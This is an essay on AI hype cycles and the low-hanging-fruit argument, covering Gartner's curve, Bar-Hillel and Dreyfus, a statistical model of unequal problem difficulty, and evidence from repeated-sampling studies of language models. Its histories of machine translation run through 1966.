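# Hype Cycles and Low-Hanging Fruit in AI Research: What Early Successes Say About Remaining Difficulty

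## What hype cycles and low-hanging fruit mean in AI research

In AI research, low-hanging fruit means the problems that a new method can solve with little effort, whether or not they looked easy beforehand. A hype cycle is a proposed pattern in which expectations about a technology climb to a peak, drop into a trough and then level out on a plateau. The consultancy Gartner drew the best-known version. People use both ideas to try to explain why an early success led to a wrong forecast, as happened with machine translation. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English, and predictions of imminent breakthroughs followed. The computer had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated a hand-picked set of 49 sentences. In 1966 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate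 and more expensive than human translation.

The low-hanging fruit claim is that the first problems a method solves are easier for it than the rest, so its later progress will be slower than its early solve rate suggests. The solve rate is the share of the remaining problems that the method solves per unit of time or effort, and the remaining problems are those in a stated set that it has not yet solved.

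Suppose a method solves 40 problems out of 100 in its first month. If the solve rate stays at 40 per cent, the method solves 24 of the remaining 60 in the next month, and after six months about five are left. The monthly count falls because fewer problems remain, although nothing has become harder. Suppose instead that the remaining 60 are much harder and the method solves only 4 per cent of them a month. After six months about 49 are left. A forecaster who has seen only the first month cannot tell which of these will happen. To tell them apart later, the forecaster has to check whether the solve rate has fallen, because the monthly count falls in both cases.

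The two futures differ in their difficulty distribution, which is how the problems in a set are spread from easy to hard for a given method. The method matters because multiplying two ten-digit numbers is trivial for a calculator but tedious for a person. Often the hard end is a long tail, a large number of cases that are each rare or obscure. In translation, these would be unusual word senses and constructions. Each rarely appears, but most long texts contain a few.

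If "easy" just means "solved early", the claim that the easy problems were solved first is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. The claim is informative only if someone can measure difficulty, or the solve rate, without relying on which problems were solved first.

### Attention, capability and remaining difficulty

People who argue about AI progress tend not to distinguish between the attention a technique gets, what it can do, and how hard the remaining problems are. Attention, which includes money, headlines and the number of people working on the technique, can change while the other two stay the same.

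An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research after a boom. Funding sometimes falls because the problems turned out to be hard, but it also falls for other reasons, so a winter doesn't prove difficulty, though people often read it that way. In 1987 the market for computers specialised for LISP, then the preferred programming language of American AI researchers, collapsed largely because general-purpose workstations had become a good alternative.

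A period's reputation as an AI winter also doesn't reliably track how much research was going on. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) collected sixteen published illustrations of the history of AI and rescaled each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest was −10. The illustrations generally present 1995 to 2010 as a winter, but none mentions the research boom between 2000 and 2010 around the Semantic Web, a plan to structure web content so that software could reason over it. Part of the reason may be that the standard classification of computer science files the Semantic Web under information systems rather than AI. The illustrations are impressions rather than measurements of funding, so they cannot establish how severe the winter was. The boom in papers is also only evidence of attention. The Semantic Web later faded from view, and publication counts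 don't show whether its problems were too hard or researchers had moved on.

Capability is easier to observe than remaining difficulty, but people misread it too. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which they score AI systems. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recounts a 2019 case in which Niven and Kao investigated why BERT, a language model, did well on a test of reasoning about arguments. They traced its performance to statistical cues in the data. The high score had made it seem that BERT could reason about arguments when it was relying on these cues, so any forecast about harder arguments based on that score would have been wrong about what BERT could already do.

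### Extrapolating too far and dismissing too early

Extrapolating too far means projecting the early solve rate onto problems that are harder for the method. A related mistake, the first-step fallacy, is treating a limited early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf with some independence, are a good example because one forecaster revisited his own forecast. In 1996 Nwana warned that information-based organisations that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". According to Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, he and Ndumu wrote three years later that the assumptions had been too high.

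Dismissing a method too early means writing off real progress as easy wins and concluding that the method has little potential left. Neural networks went through several rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment before their breakthrough in the 2010s, and anyone who had treated an earlier disappointment as final would have been badly wrong. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen similarly argue that the inflated expectations for agents in the 1990s do not prove anything about today's expectations.

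One source of early dismissal is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. A popular short version, Tesler's theorem, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text and recognising speech, once central problems in AI, are now ordinary engineering. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that it had relied on brute force rather than understanding.

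The effect distorts forecasts. If observers stop counting problems as "real" AI once they are solved, only unsolved problems remain on the list, and the field appears to have made no progress. Some philosophers reply that the reclassification can be justified, since a success may show that a task never needed the ability people had associated with it. That seems right for chess. Deep Blue's critics could be correct about how it won, and also correct that the same search would not carry over to conversation. But the claim about conversation needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from chess looking mechanical in hindsight.

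### Gartner's hype cycle

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in a research report in 1995, and the chart proved popular enough to become an annual publication. According to Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, Gartner was by then issuing around 100 hype cycles a year, covering about 1,900 technologies. Each places technologies at points along the same curve, which has five phases:

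1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough or early demonstration draws publicity, often before any usable product exists.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: a number of success stories circulate, often alongside many failures.
3. Trough of disillusionment: trials fail to deliver, interest wanes, and some suppliers give up.
4. Slope of enlightenment: people learn where the technology is useful, and second- and third-generation products appear.
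5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Fenn said the trough comes when "people realize that these things are harder than we thought they'd be" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). On this reading, the chart is a version of the claim about low-hanging fruit, except that it ends with the technology succeeding.

The hype cycle curve combines two others. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rise through excitement and imitation and fall when limitations become evident. The other is an S-curve of technical maturity, which increases slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off at the technology's inherent limits. Early on, maturity is close to zero, so the combined curve follows the bell. Once the bell has subsided, the combined curve follows the top of the S. The recovery and plateau therefore depend on the assumption that the S-curve ends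 well above zero, which excludes technologies whose remaining problems are never solved.

### What happened when people checked

Steinert and Leifer (2010) published the earliest of the academic checks, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*. They followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaic generation and electricity generation from gasified coal), they compared Gartner's results with counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticized the method and recommended that Gartner adopt an explicit mathematical model to quantify its placements. Three technologies are too few to estimate how often the curve fits, but the criticism of the method does not depend on the sample.

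*Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) covers three quite different cases, internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concludes that hype patterns "vary a lot". In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the research, searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles, and reported "incongruences" with Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within existing models of technology life cycles.

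The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts after finding no useful retrospective. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints part of his review. The technologies on the 1995 chart had very different fates. Object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready, took decades longer to mature. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said that Gartner's predictions had not held up "that well." Mullany found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable hype cycle, and that Gartner had missed most of the period's important technologies early in their adoption.

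In 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others became widely used without going through this cycle. The column estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough did not rise again.

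These figures are the nearest thing to a base rate for hyped technologies in general. A forecaster who treated such technologies as a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, would expect a technology in the trough to stay there more often than not. I am wary of relying on the six in ten figure, though, because it must depend on how long one waits before counting a technology as a failure, and neural networks would have counted as one for a long time.

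The charts are also flawed as data. David Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that some technologies vanish from later editions, while smartphones first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment without ever having been at the peak. Anyone who looks only at the technologies still on the chart will overestimate how often technologies recover.

### Why expectations do not measure difficulty

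Even if the hype cycle fitted every technology, it would be a poor guide to how hard the remaining problems are. By Gartner's own description, the vertical axis measures expectations, which depend on much besides difficulty. In 2023 Gartner had cloud AI services on the slope of enlightenment, but in 2024 it moved them backwards. Its reasons, quoted in THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024), were the number of new generative AI services on the market and customers' trouble with capacity, reliability, frequent model updates and fluctuating costs. Some of those complaints are technical, but complaints about fluctuating costs have little to do with which problems the next model will solve. Gartner (2026) has since framed its latest AI chart around whether companies can account for what their AI is doing and what it costs, which is a reasonable concern for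 a company but a different subject from the difficulty of research problems.

Hashemi and colleagues built a model in which slow information alone produces a peak and a trough. Opinions about a new technology, all initially enthusiastic, enter a pool at a rate λ. B experts take opinions out to examine them, always choosing the one that has waited longest, and each expert examines μ opinions per unit of time. If an opinion is still enthusiastic, it goes back into the pool and its wait starts again. If it has waited longer than a limit T, it has turned sceptical because the technology's drawbacks have had time to emerge, and the expert discards it. The number of opinions in the pool, N, represents the collective expectation.

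At first the experts discard nothing and N grows at the rate λ. But a new arrival waits for roughly N/(Bμ), so once N passes BμT, new arrivals will turn sceptical before an expert reaches them. They still sit in the queue for a time T, while N keeps growing. Then the experts reach them and discard one after another, and N collapses.

The size and timing of the collapse depend on λ, B, μ and T, none of which measures how much work it would take to fix the drawbacks. Fixing them might take a week of engineering or might be impossible. The model assumes that there are drawbacks to find, and it shows how a slump could happen rather than what caused any actual one. Still, it shows that expectations can crash even when the remaining work isn't hard.

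The inference fails for generative AI as well. According to Prospect's *escaping the tech hype cycle*, Gartner's 2024 chart showed generative AI entering the trough, two to five years from the plateau, and autonomous agents still climbing towards the peak. The two-to-five-year estimate is Gartner's judgement and does not follow from the shape of the curve. Buyers' disappointment also could not show whether a change in training would soon make more problems solvable. One such change produced reasoning models, which are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering.

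### What a fair test needs

Thais defines AI hype as claims about AI systems that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support here means properly designed and reproducible research, results that hold outside the original experiment, and a precise description of what the system did. The standard is aimed at overclaiming, but it applies equally to the claim that a method has run out of easy problems.

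The claim about early solve rates first requires a set of problems fixed in advance. Otherwise enthusiasts can add problems after learning that the method solves them, and sceptics can drop solved problems by saying they were never interesting. Benchmarks meet this requirement until they saturate, when the best scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems.

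The test also has to count every attempt, because researchers and companies announce successes more readily than failures, which leaves the true success rate unknown. Counting attempts also helps when the amount of effort changes. If half the researchers leave a field, the number of problems solved per year will probably drop, even though each problem is as hard as before. Solutions per attempt, or per hour of work or computation, would not drop just because fewer people were working.

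Finally, somebody has to rate the problems for difficulty before the results are known, since nearly anything looks easy once it is done. One common measure is the time a skilled person needs. It is the basis for the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. But human time measures difficulty for humans, while the claim is about difficulty for the method, which nobody can observe directly without running the method. If a method's early successes are spread evenly across the human ratings, they may not have been low-hanging fruit, or the ratings may have little to do with what is difficult for the method. To find out which, researchers would have to keep trying the method on the remaining problems, with the same effort per problem, and see whether the solve rate falls.

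## Theory: why first successes can mislead about the rest

A method's first successes can mislead people about the remaining problems for two main reasons. One is that the remaining problems may need something the method lacks altogether, in which case the early successes were never steps towards the goal. Overlooking this possibility is the first-step fallacy. The other reason is statistical, as the solve rate can fall simply because a method solves mostly easy problems first.

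### Bar-Hillel on machine translation

The first-step argument began with machine translation. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year. He visited almost all the major American research centres and reviewed their progress in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960).

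Early progress had won over many sceptics, and many researchers came to feel that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because researchers had solved many problems but "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to the survey, Bar-Hillel used arithmetic to show how people had overestimated their progress. If the words of a twenty-word Russian sentence have two English renderings each on average, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four. Only about eighty combinations remain, so the program seems to have done more than 99 per cent of the work. But every sentence still contains four words that its rules could not resolve.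 Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of a job takes only a quarter of the effort that went into the first four fifths. He expected it to take many times that effort, and a few per cent to remain out of reach whatever anyone did.

His example of a hard problem was a very simple sentence. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the text continues: "The box was in the pen." Any competent reader of English sees at once that this pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work that out. He reasoned in four steps:

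1. The surrounding words do not settle the meaning. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that one could identify the right meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers.
2. Readers settle the meaning with knowledge of the world. They know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen.
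3. To do the same, a machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary.
4. Nobody could supply one, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

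Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain any. The frequency hardly mattered to his argument, because if they occurred even sometimes, a publisher who wanted human quality would have to pay a person to check the output. He objected only to the goal of fully automatic translation as good as a human's. He wanted researchers to build systems in which a machine and a human editor shared the work, and he thought such systems could soon be commercial.

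The weak point in Bar-Hillel's argument is the move from "nobody has proposed a way", a fact about 1960, to "no imaginable program", a forecast about every method anyone might ever invent. He stood by the forecast two years later, writing that he and a growing minority were now quite certain that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

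### Dreyfus and the tree-climber

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended this argument from translation to AI as a whole. He quoted Bar-Hillel's remarks about the simplest problems as a paradigm for the field. He found the same pattern in game playing and problem solving, where programs did well on simple tasks and then improved slowly or not at all. In 1960, for example, Herbert Gelernter, whose program could prove elementary theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

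Dreyfus also objected to how AI researchers talked about progress. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited an anthology of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon.

Laid out in full, the reasoning he objected to has three premises and a conclusion:

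- Success: the method has solved some problems in the area.
- Continuum: the remaining problems differ from those only in degree.
- Pace: the method will go on solving problems at roughly the rate it has shown so far.
- Conclusion: the method will reach the goal, and fairly soon.

People usually agree that the early success was real. The 80% fallacy is the mistake of expecting the remaining work to go at the same pace. The first-step fallacy is mainly the mistake of assuming that the success lies on a continuum with the final goal, like thinking that a man who has got nearer the moon by climbing a tree could reach it by becoming a better climber.

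Dreyfus saw two possible explanations for a slowdown. Researchers might be on a continuum where each gain takes more effort than the last, as it does for an object accelerating towards the speed of light, or they might be in the position of the tree-climber. He decided that they were tree-climbers, and his reason did not depend on which tasks programs had already managed. He classified tasks by what they require. He thought computers could handle tasks that need only rote association, such as word-by-word translation with a dictionary, and tasks with simple, explicit rules, such as draughts. Ordinary language and other tasks that depend on unstated context he considered totally intractable for digital computers. Chess and go formed a separate class because they have explicit rules but far too many positions for a program to enumerate (the combinatorial explosion), and he expected computers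 to have only limited success with them. On this view, early programs had done well because researchers had started with the tasks that suited computers.

Dreyfus said in advance which tasks were hard, so later events could show him to be wrong. His opponents thought he had no grounds for placing the limit where he did. Feigenbaum and Feldman wrote that nobody had ever produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle. Paul Armer, also writing in their anthology, accepted that there might be a limit but saw no evidence that the machines of the day were close to it. Dreyfus answered that the current difficulties suggested it was near. This was weak evidence, because programs would stall at a real limit but would also stall if the computers were too slow or if nobody had yet had the right idea.

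Dreyfus developed the critique further in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, and was still making it in 2012, when he published a history of first-step fallacies that credited the idea to Bar-Hillel. By then he was stressing that first-step thinking assumes the last step will succeed. Researchers can't tell how much closer a result has brought them to a goal unless they know their approach can reach it.

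### Mitchell's version

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the argument for the era of deep learning, in which programmers train large neural networks on data. She described four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI too soon. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM had called its question-answering system Watson a first step into "cognitive systems", and others had described the language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell objected that none of these systems had common sense, by which she meant broad everyday knowledge of the world and the ability to use it in new situations. Bar-Hillel's computer lacked more or less the same thing when it had to interpret the word "pen".

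Two of the other fallacies help explain why people find the continuum believable. One is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Mitchell argued that people are largely unaware of how complicated their own perception and everyday reasoning are, so they underestimate the problems that depend on them. The other is naming programs and tests after the human abilities researchers hope they have or measure. A high score on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title sounds like the ability to read, even if the system relied on statistical cues, as BERT did.

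Mitchell's own examples show how hard it is to predict which problems will be difficult. She listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, though translation had been Bar-Hillel's standard example of something they could not do. She put carrying on a conversation among the hardest, but large language models can now converse in many languages, as even sceptics about them accept. This shows that an observer can correctly identify a missing ability and still be wrong about which tasks require it, though it does not prove that the models have common sense as Mitchell uses the term.

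### Some first steps did lead on

The main objection to the first-step argument is that some first steps did lead to the goal, and the argument gives no way to tell beforehand which ones will. By Dreyfus's account, a chess program at Los Alamos in 1956 played legally but poorly on a reduced board, and nine years later the only improvement seemed to be that a machine now played poorly on a full-sized one. But Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching through possible moves, as the early programs had, with far faster hardware and decades of refinement.

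Translation is a less clear case. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, revisited Dreyfus's criticisms with an example much like Bar-Hillel's: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system that applies hand-written rules to one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" as the bird. A statistical system trained on a large body of translated text can choose the verb, because "duck" near "football" usually means the movement. Large language models use much more of the context. The paper concludes that these models' strong performance calls Dreyfus's critique into question, at least judging by behaviour alone.

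So Weaver's suggestion, which Bar-Hillel had treated as a fallacy, was closer to the eventual solution than the universal encyclopedia was. Developers trained systems on so much text that the systems could usually choose the right meaning without anyone writing down the relative sizes of boxes and pens. Bar-Hillel's forecast has therefore held up much worse than his criticism of the programs of his day, since the later success came from learning on large amounts of text and not from writing more rules. The first-step argument was right about rule-based translation as a method but wrong about translation as a goal.

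The researchers targeted by the argument also complained that critics exaggerated what they had believed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1958 to write programs with common sense. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, recalled that this had seemed difficult even then, and that he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. Others objected that the critics' own claims of impossibility were careless. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked the claim that no computer-controlled arm could reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

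At most, the first-step argument shows that early successes are weak evidence that a method will eventually succeed. It doesn't show that the method will fail, because a bad argument for success can still have a true conclusion. Anyone who predicts failure needs to name an obstacle and explain why the method won't overcome it.

### The argument against Amodei's forecast

Bergstrom and West recently applied the argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from their online course about large language models. They quote him as predicting that by 2026 or 2027 there will be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". They say much of the optimism about language models relies on the fallacy, which they define as the idea that surprisingly large progress in the recent past makes even greater progress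 in the near future inevitable.

This definition is broader than Dreyfus's because it covers mistakes about pace as well as about the continuum. It applies to Amodei's forecast only if he based it solely on recent progress, and the lesson does not cover his reasons. His window also runs to the end of 2027, so nobody can score the forecast yet.

The lesson does describe obstacles, however. Bergstrom and West think language models will struggle with rare situations because these are missing from the training data. They repeat the writer Ted Chiang's example of self-driving cars that crash into an overturned lorry, when a person taking a first driving lesson would know to stop. They also expect developers to run out of human-written text. Models would then train on text from other models, and their output would degrade with each generation, which researchers call model collapse.

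The argument about rare situations concerns the long tail, the large number of unusual events that a driver or a language model may meet. It is at least partly about the pace of progress, because more experience and better training might shrink the tail without removing it. Bergstrom and West say that model collapse would not be a serious problem if developers could reliably recognise machine-written text and leave it out of training data. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also provides training without new human text. Bergstrom and West's lesson opens by mocking people who say that language models "can't do math yet" but will improve. Language models have since improved at mathematics very quickly, so those people were right about mathematics.

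### A model of unequal difficulty

A simple statistical model quantifies the mistake about pace. Take 100 problems, and suppose that in any month a method has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 50 easy ones and a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. In the first month it solves about 25 easy problems and one hard one, so the solve rate is 26 per cent. With about 25 easy and 49 hard problems left, the solve rate in the second month is about 18 per cent. After six months, when hardly any easy problems remain, it is below 3 per cent. The rate falls because the easy problems have been solved, even though each remaining problem is exactly as hard as it was at the start.

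The full model gives every problem its own solve rate r, because real problems do not fall into just two groups. The chance that a problem is still unsolved after t months is e^(−rt). The rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that cannot be negative. Its mean m is the average solve rate at the start, and its shape k controls how unequal the problems are. The rates are nearly equal when k is large, but when k is small, most are well below the average and a few are far above it.

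To find the share of all problems still unsolved, one averages e^(−rt) over the distribution. The gamma density is proportional to r^(k−1) e^(−kr/m). Multiplying it by e^(−rt) changes the exponent from −(k/m)r to −(k/m + t)r, and integrating over all r gives

share unsolved after t months = (1 + mt/k)^(−k)

As k grows, this approaches e^(−mt), the constant-rate case. For any finite k, the average solve rate of the problems still unsolved at time t is m/(1 + mt/k), which starts at m and keeps falling.

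The problems still unsolved also follow a gamma distribution, with the same shape k and a lower mean. However many problems the method has solved, the remaining ones vary as much relative to their average as the original set did, so some are always much easier than the rest. A late batch of quick solutions therefore doesn't show that the hard part is over.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 problems, with m = 0.2 a month and k = 0.5. Their solve rates are very unequal. Half are below about 0.09 a month, and a tenth are below about 0.003, which means an expected wait of more than 26 years for each problem in that tenth.

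After one month the share unsolved is 1.4^(−0.5), or 0.845, so the method has solved about 155 problems. A forecaster who assumes that it will keep solving the same share of the remaining problems each month expects 867 solved after a year and 90 per cent after 14 months. In the model, the method has solved only 585 after a year and needs about 248 months, more than twenty years, to reach 90 per cent.

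The forecaster gets a warning in the second month, when the constant rate implies 131 solutions and the model gives 100. But k can hardly be estimated from the first month alone. With k = 2 and a mean of about 0.18, the method would also solve 155 problems in the first month, and would reach 90 per cent after about 25 months. The same first result is therefore compatible with finishing 90 per cent of the work in 14, 25 or 248 months.

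All of this assumes that the method does not improve and that people do not work harder. If effective effort (the amount of work and computation, multiplied by how much the method has improved at using it) instead doubles every six months, the total after t calendar months is (6/ln 2)(2^(t/6) − 1), measured in months of work at the starting rate. This total replaces t in the formula. It reaches 248 after only about 29 calendar months, when the method passes 90 per cent.

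| Problems solved out of 1,000 | Constant-rate forecast | Unequal difficulty, steady effort | Unequal difficulty, effort doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 155 | 155 | 162 |
| After 6 months | 636 | 458 | 527 |
| After 12 months | 867 | 585 | 704 |
| After 24 months | 982 | 693 | 863 |
| Time to 90 per cent | 14 months | 248 months | 29 months |

The first-month totals of 155 and 162 are so close that the difference could easily be due to chance. But if effort is doubling, a forecaster who ignores the differences in difficulty expects to reach 90 per cent in about half the time it takes, while one who allows for them but assumes the method won't change expects it to take more than eight times as long as it does. The same early data can lead a forecaster to extrapolate too far or to dismiss the method too early, depending on how fast the method improves.

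Growing effort can also hide the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems. The monthly solve rate falls from 16 per cent in the first month to just under 6 per cent, then levels off because the growth in effort offsets the increasing difficulty. Progress then looks steady from month to month, even though each solution takes more effort than the last. If effort stops growing, the solve rate falls again.

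### Evidence from repeated sampling

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which a language model tries the same problems many times. The model and the problems stay fixed, and the number of attempts measures the effort. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

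One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects whose own tests can check each proposed fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt at each, 29.6 per cent with five and 56 per cent with 250. If every issue had been equally hard, with a 15.9 per cent chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have solved about 58 per cent of them, roughly what the model achieved with 250, and 250 attempts would have solved practically all.

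On 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts and 98.44 per cent with 10,000, so the unsolved share fell about elevenfold. With k = 0.5, as in the worked example, the formula implies a tenfold drop once most problems are solved. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because it rests on two points and only two problems were still unsolved at the end.

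Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where the slow gains come from. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls exponentially, by the same fraction with every extra attempt. But across a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues had found something much closer to a power law, in which cutting the failures by a given fraction requires multiplying the number of attempts rather than adding a fixed number. Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the data for the Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems and found that failures fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all the problems followed a power law.

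They proved that this depends on the problems with almost no chance of success. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. Strictly, the power law holds for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the unsolved share when that share is small. A gamma density behaves like r^(k−1) near zero, so k in the worked example corresponds to b. With k = 0.5, each halving of the number of unsolved problems eventually requires quadrupling the total effort.

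The theorem also shows that differences in difficulty alone are not enough to produce the long slow stretch. If even the hardest problem has a success rate above some fixed minimum, the failures eventually fall exponentially and the method finishes fairly quickly. To predict how long the last part will take, a forecaster has to know how many problems are nearly impossible for the method, and the early successes contain very little information about those.

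These experiments measure whether any attempt produces a correct answer, but someone still has to identify it. Brown and colleagues chose among the MATH answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the best improvement was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent, although by 10,000 attempts nearly all the problems had at least one correct answer. Where answers are hard to check, usable progress may be much slower than the formula implies.

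### Where the model fails

The gamma distribution gives every problem some chance of being solved eventually, but there may be some problems that a method will never solve. Brown and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the Pythia models programming-contest problems. None of the eight models solved any of them, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. The researchers suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code. In principle, a model that gives every possible output some probability will eventually solve everything, but this would take more attempts than anyone could run. After 10,000 failures, it is also impossible to tell whether the success rate is one in a million or zero.

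A method can have a ceiling that its early results don't show. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 problems in the worked example are out of reach, and that the other 850 have an average solve rate of about 0.25 a month. The method still solves 155 problems in the first month. After a year of steady effort it has solved about 527, compared with 585 in the original example. But it never reaches 90 per cent, however fast the effort grows, because doubling a solve rate of zero leaves it at zero. The tree-climber faces the same kind of limit. The ceiling depends on the method, though, and a different method may solve some of the problems that this one can't. On the same kind of programming problems, Gemma-2B, a small model from another family, went from 0.02 per cent with one attempt to 7.1 per cent with 10,000.

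The opposite failure occurs when solving easy problems provides tools for hard ones. In the model, solving one problem has no effect on any other. But in mathematics, a lemma from the proof of an easy theorem may be the missing step in the proof of a difficult one. If this happens often, the solve rate can rise as the work goes on, and a forecast from the first month will be too low even if effort doesn't grow.

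The formula also assumes that people put the same effort into every problem. Researchers who want a success usually begin with the problems that look most promising, and those who staged the 1954 translation demonstration picked the sentences by hand. If researchers choose well, the early solve rate will be higher than the average for the whole set, and the later fall will be steeper than the formula predicts. Improvements in a method may also be uneven. The worked example assumes that each doubling of effort raises every solve rate by the same factor, but a faster computer might raise the rate for easy problems without helping with those that need a new idea. In that case the method would take longer than 29 months to reach 90 per cent.

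## Case histories: AI booms and winters from 1954 to 1993

Between 1954 and 1993, AI went through several booms in which a new method did well on its first problems and people predicted much greater success. Some of these methods then ran into obstacles like those Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had described. Others lost support for reasons that had little to do with how hard the remaining problems were.

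### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

Léon Dostert, who headed Georgetown University's language institute, wanted to show that machine translation was feasible and to attract money for it. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how Dostert's system worked. It had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. The rules chose between the equivalents, or swapped the order of two words, by checking codes attached to neighbouring items. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the next item was the ending *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

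The demonstration covered more than 60 sentences, though the usual figure is 49, the number that Paul Garvin, the project's linguist, later published. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore." About 20 were on other subjects. Journalists liked these best, but the team had written dictionary codes specifically for them. The demonstration included no questions, negatives or compound sentences.

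Dostert forecast that in five years, perhaps three, machines might well be translating important subject areas in several languages. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules. The New York Herald Tribune gave the same number for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. That vocabulary was 80 times the size of the demonstration's, but the number of rules was only about 17 times as large, so the forecast depended on each rule covering far more words than the demonstration's six rules had.

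The Georgetown group got its first research grant in 1956, studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. The rules used only adjacent items and ignored grammatical categories and clause structure, so a bigger dictionary would not have helped with most ordinary sentences. Four teams started again with different methods. This is an unusually clear case of the first-step fallacy, because the researchers themselves decided not to build on the 1954 coding.

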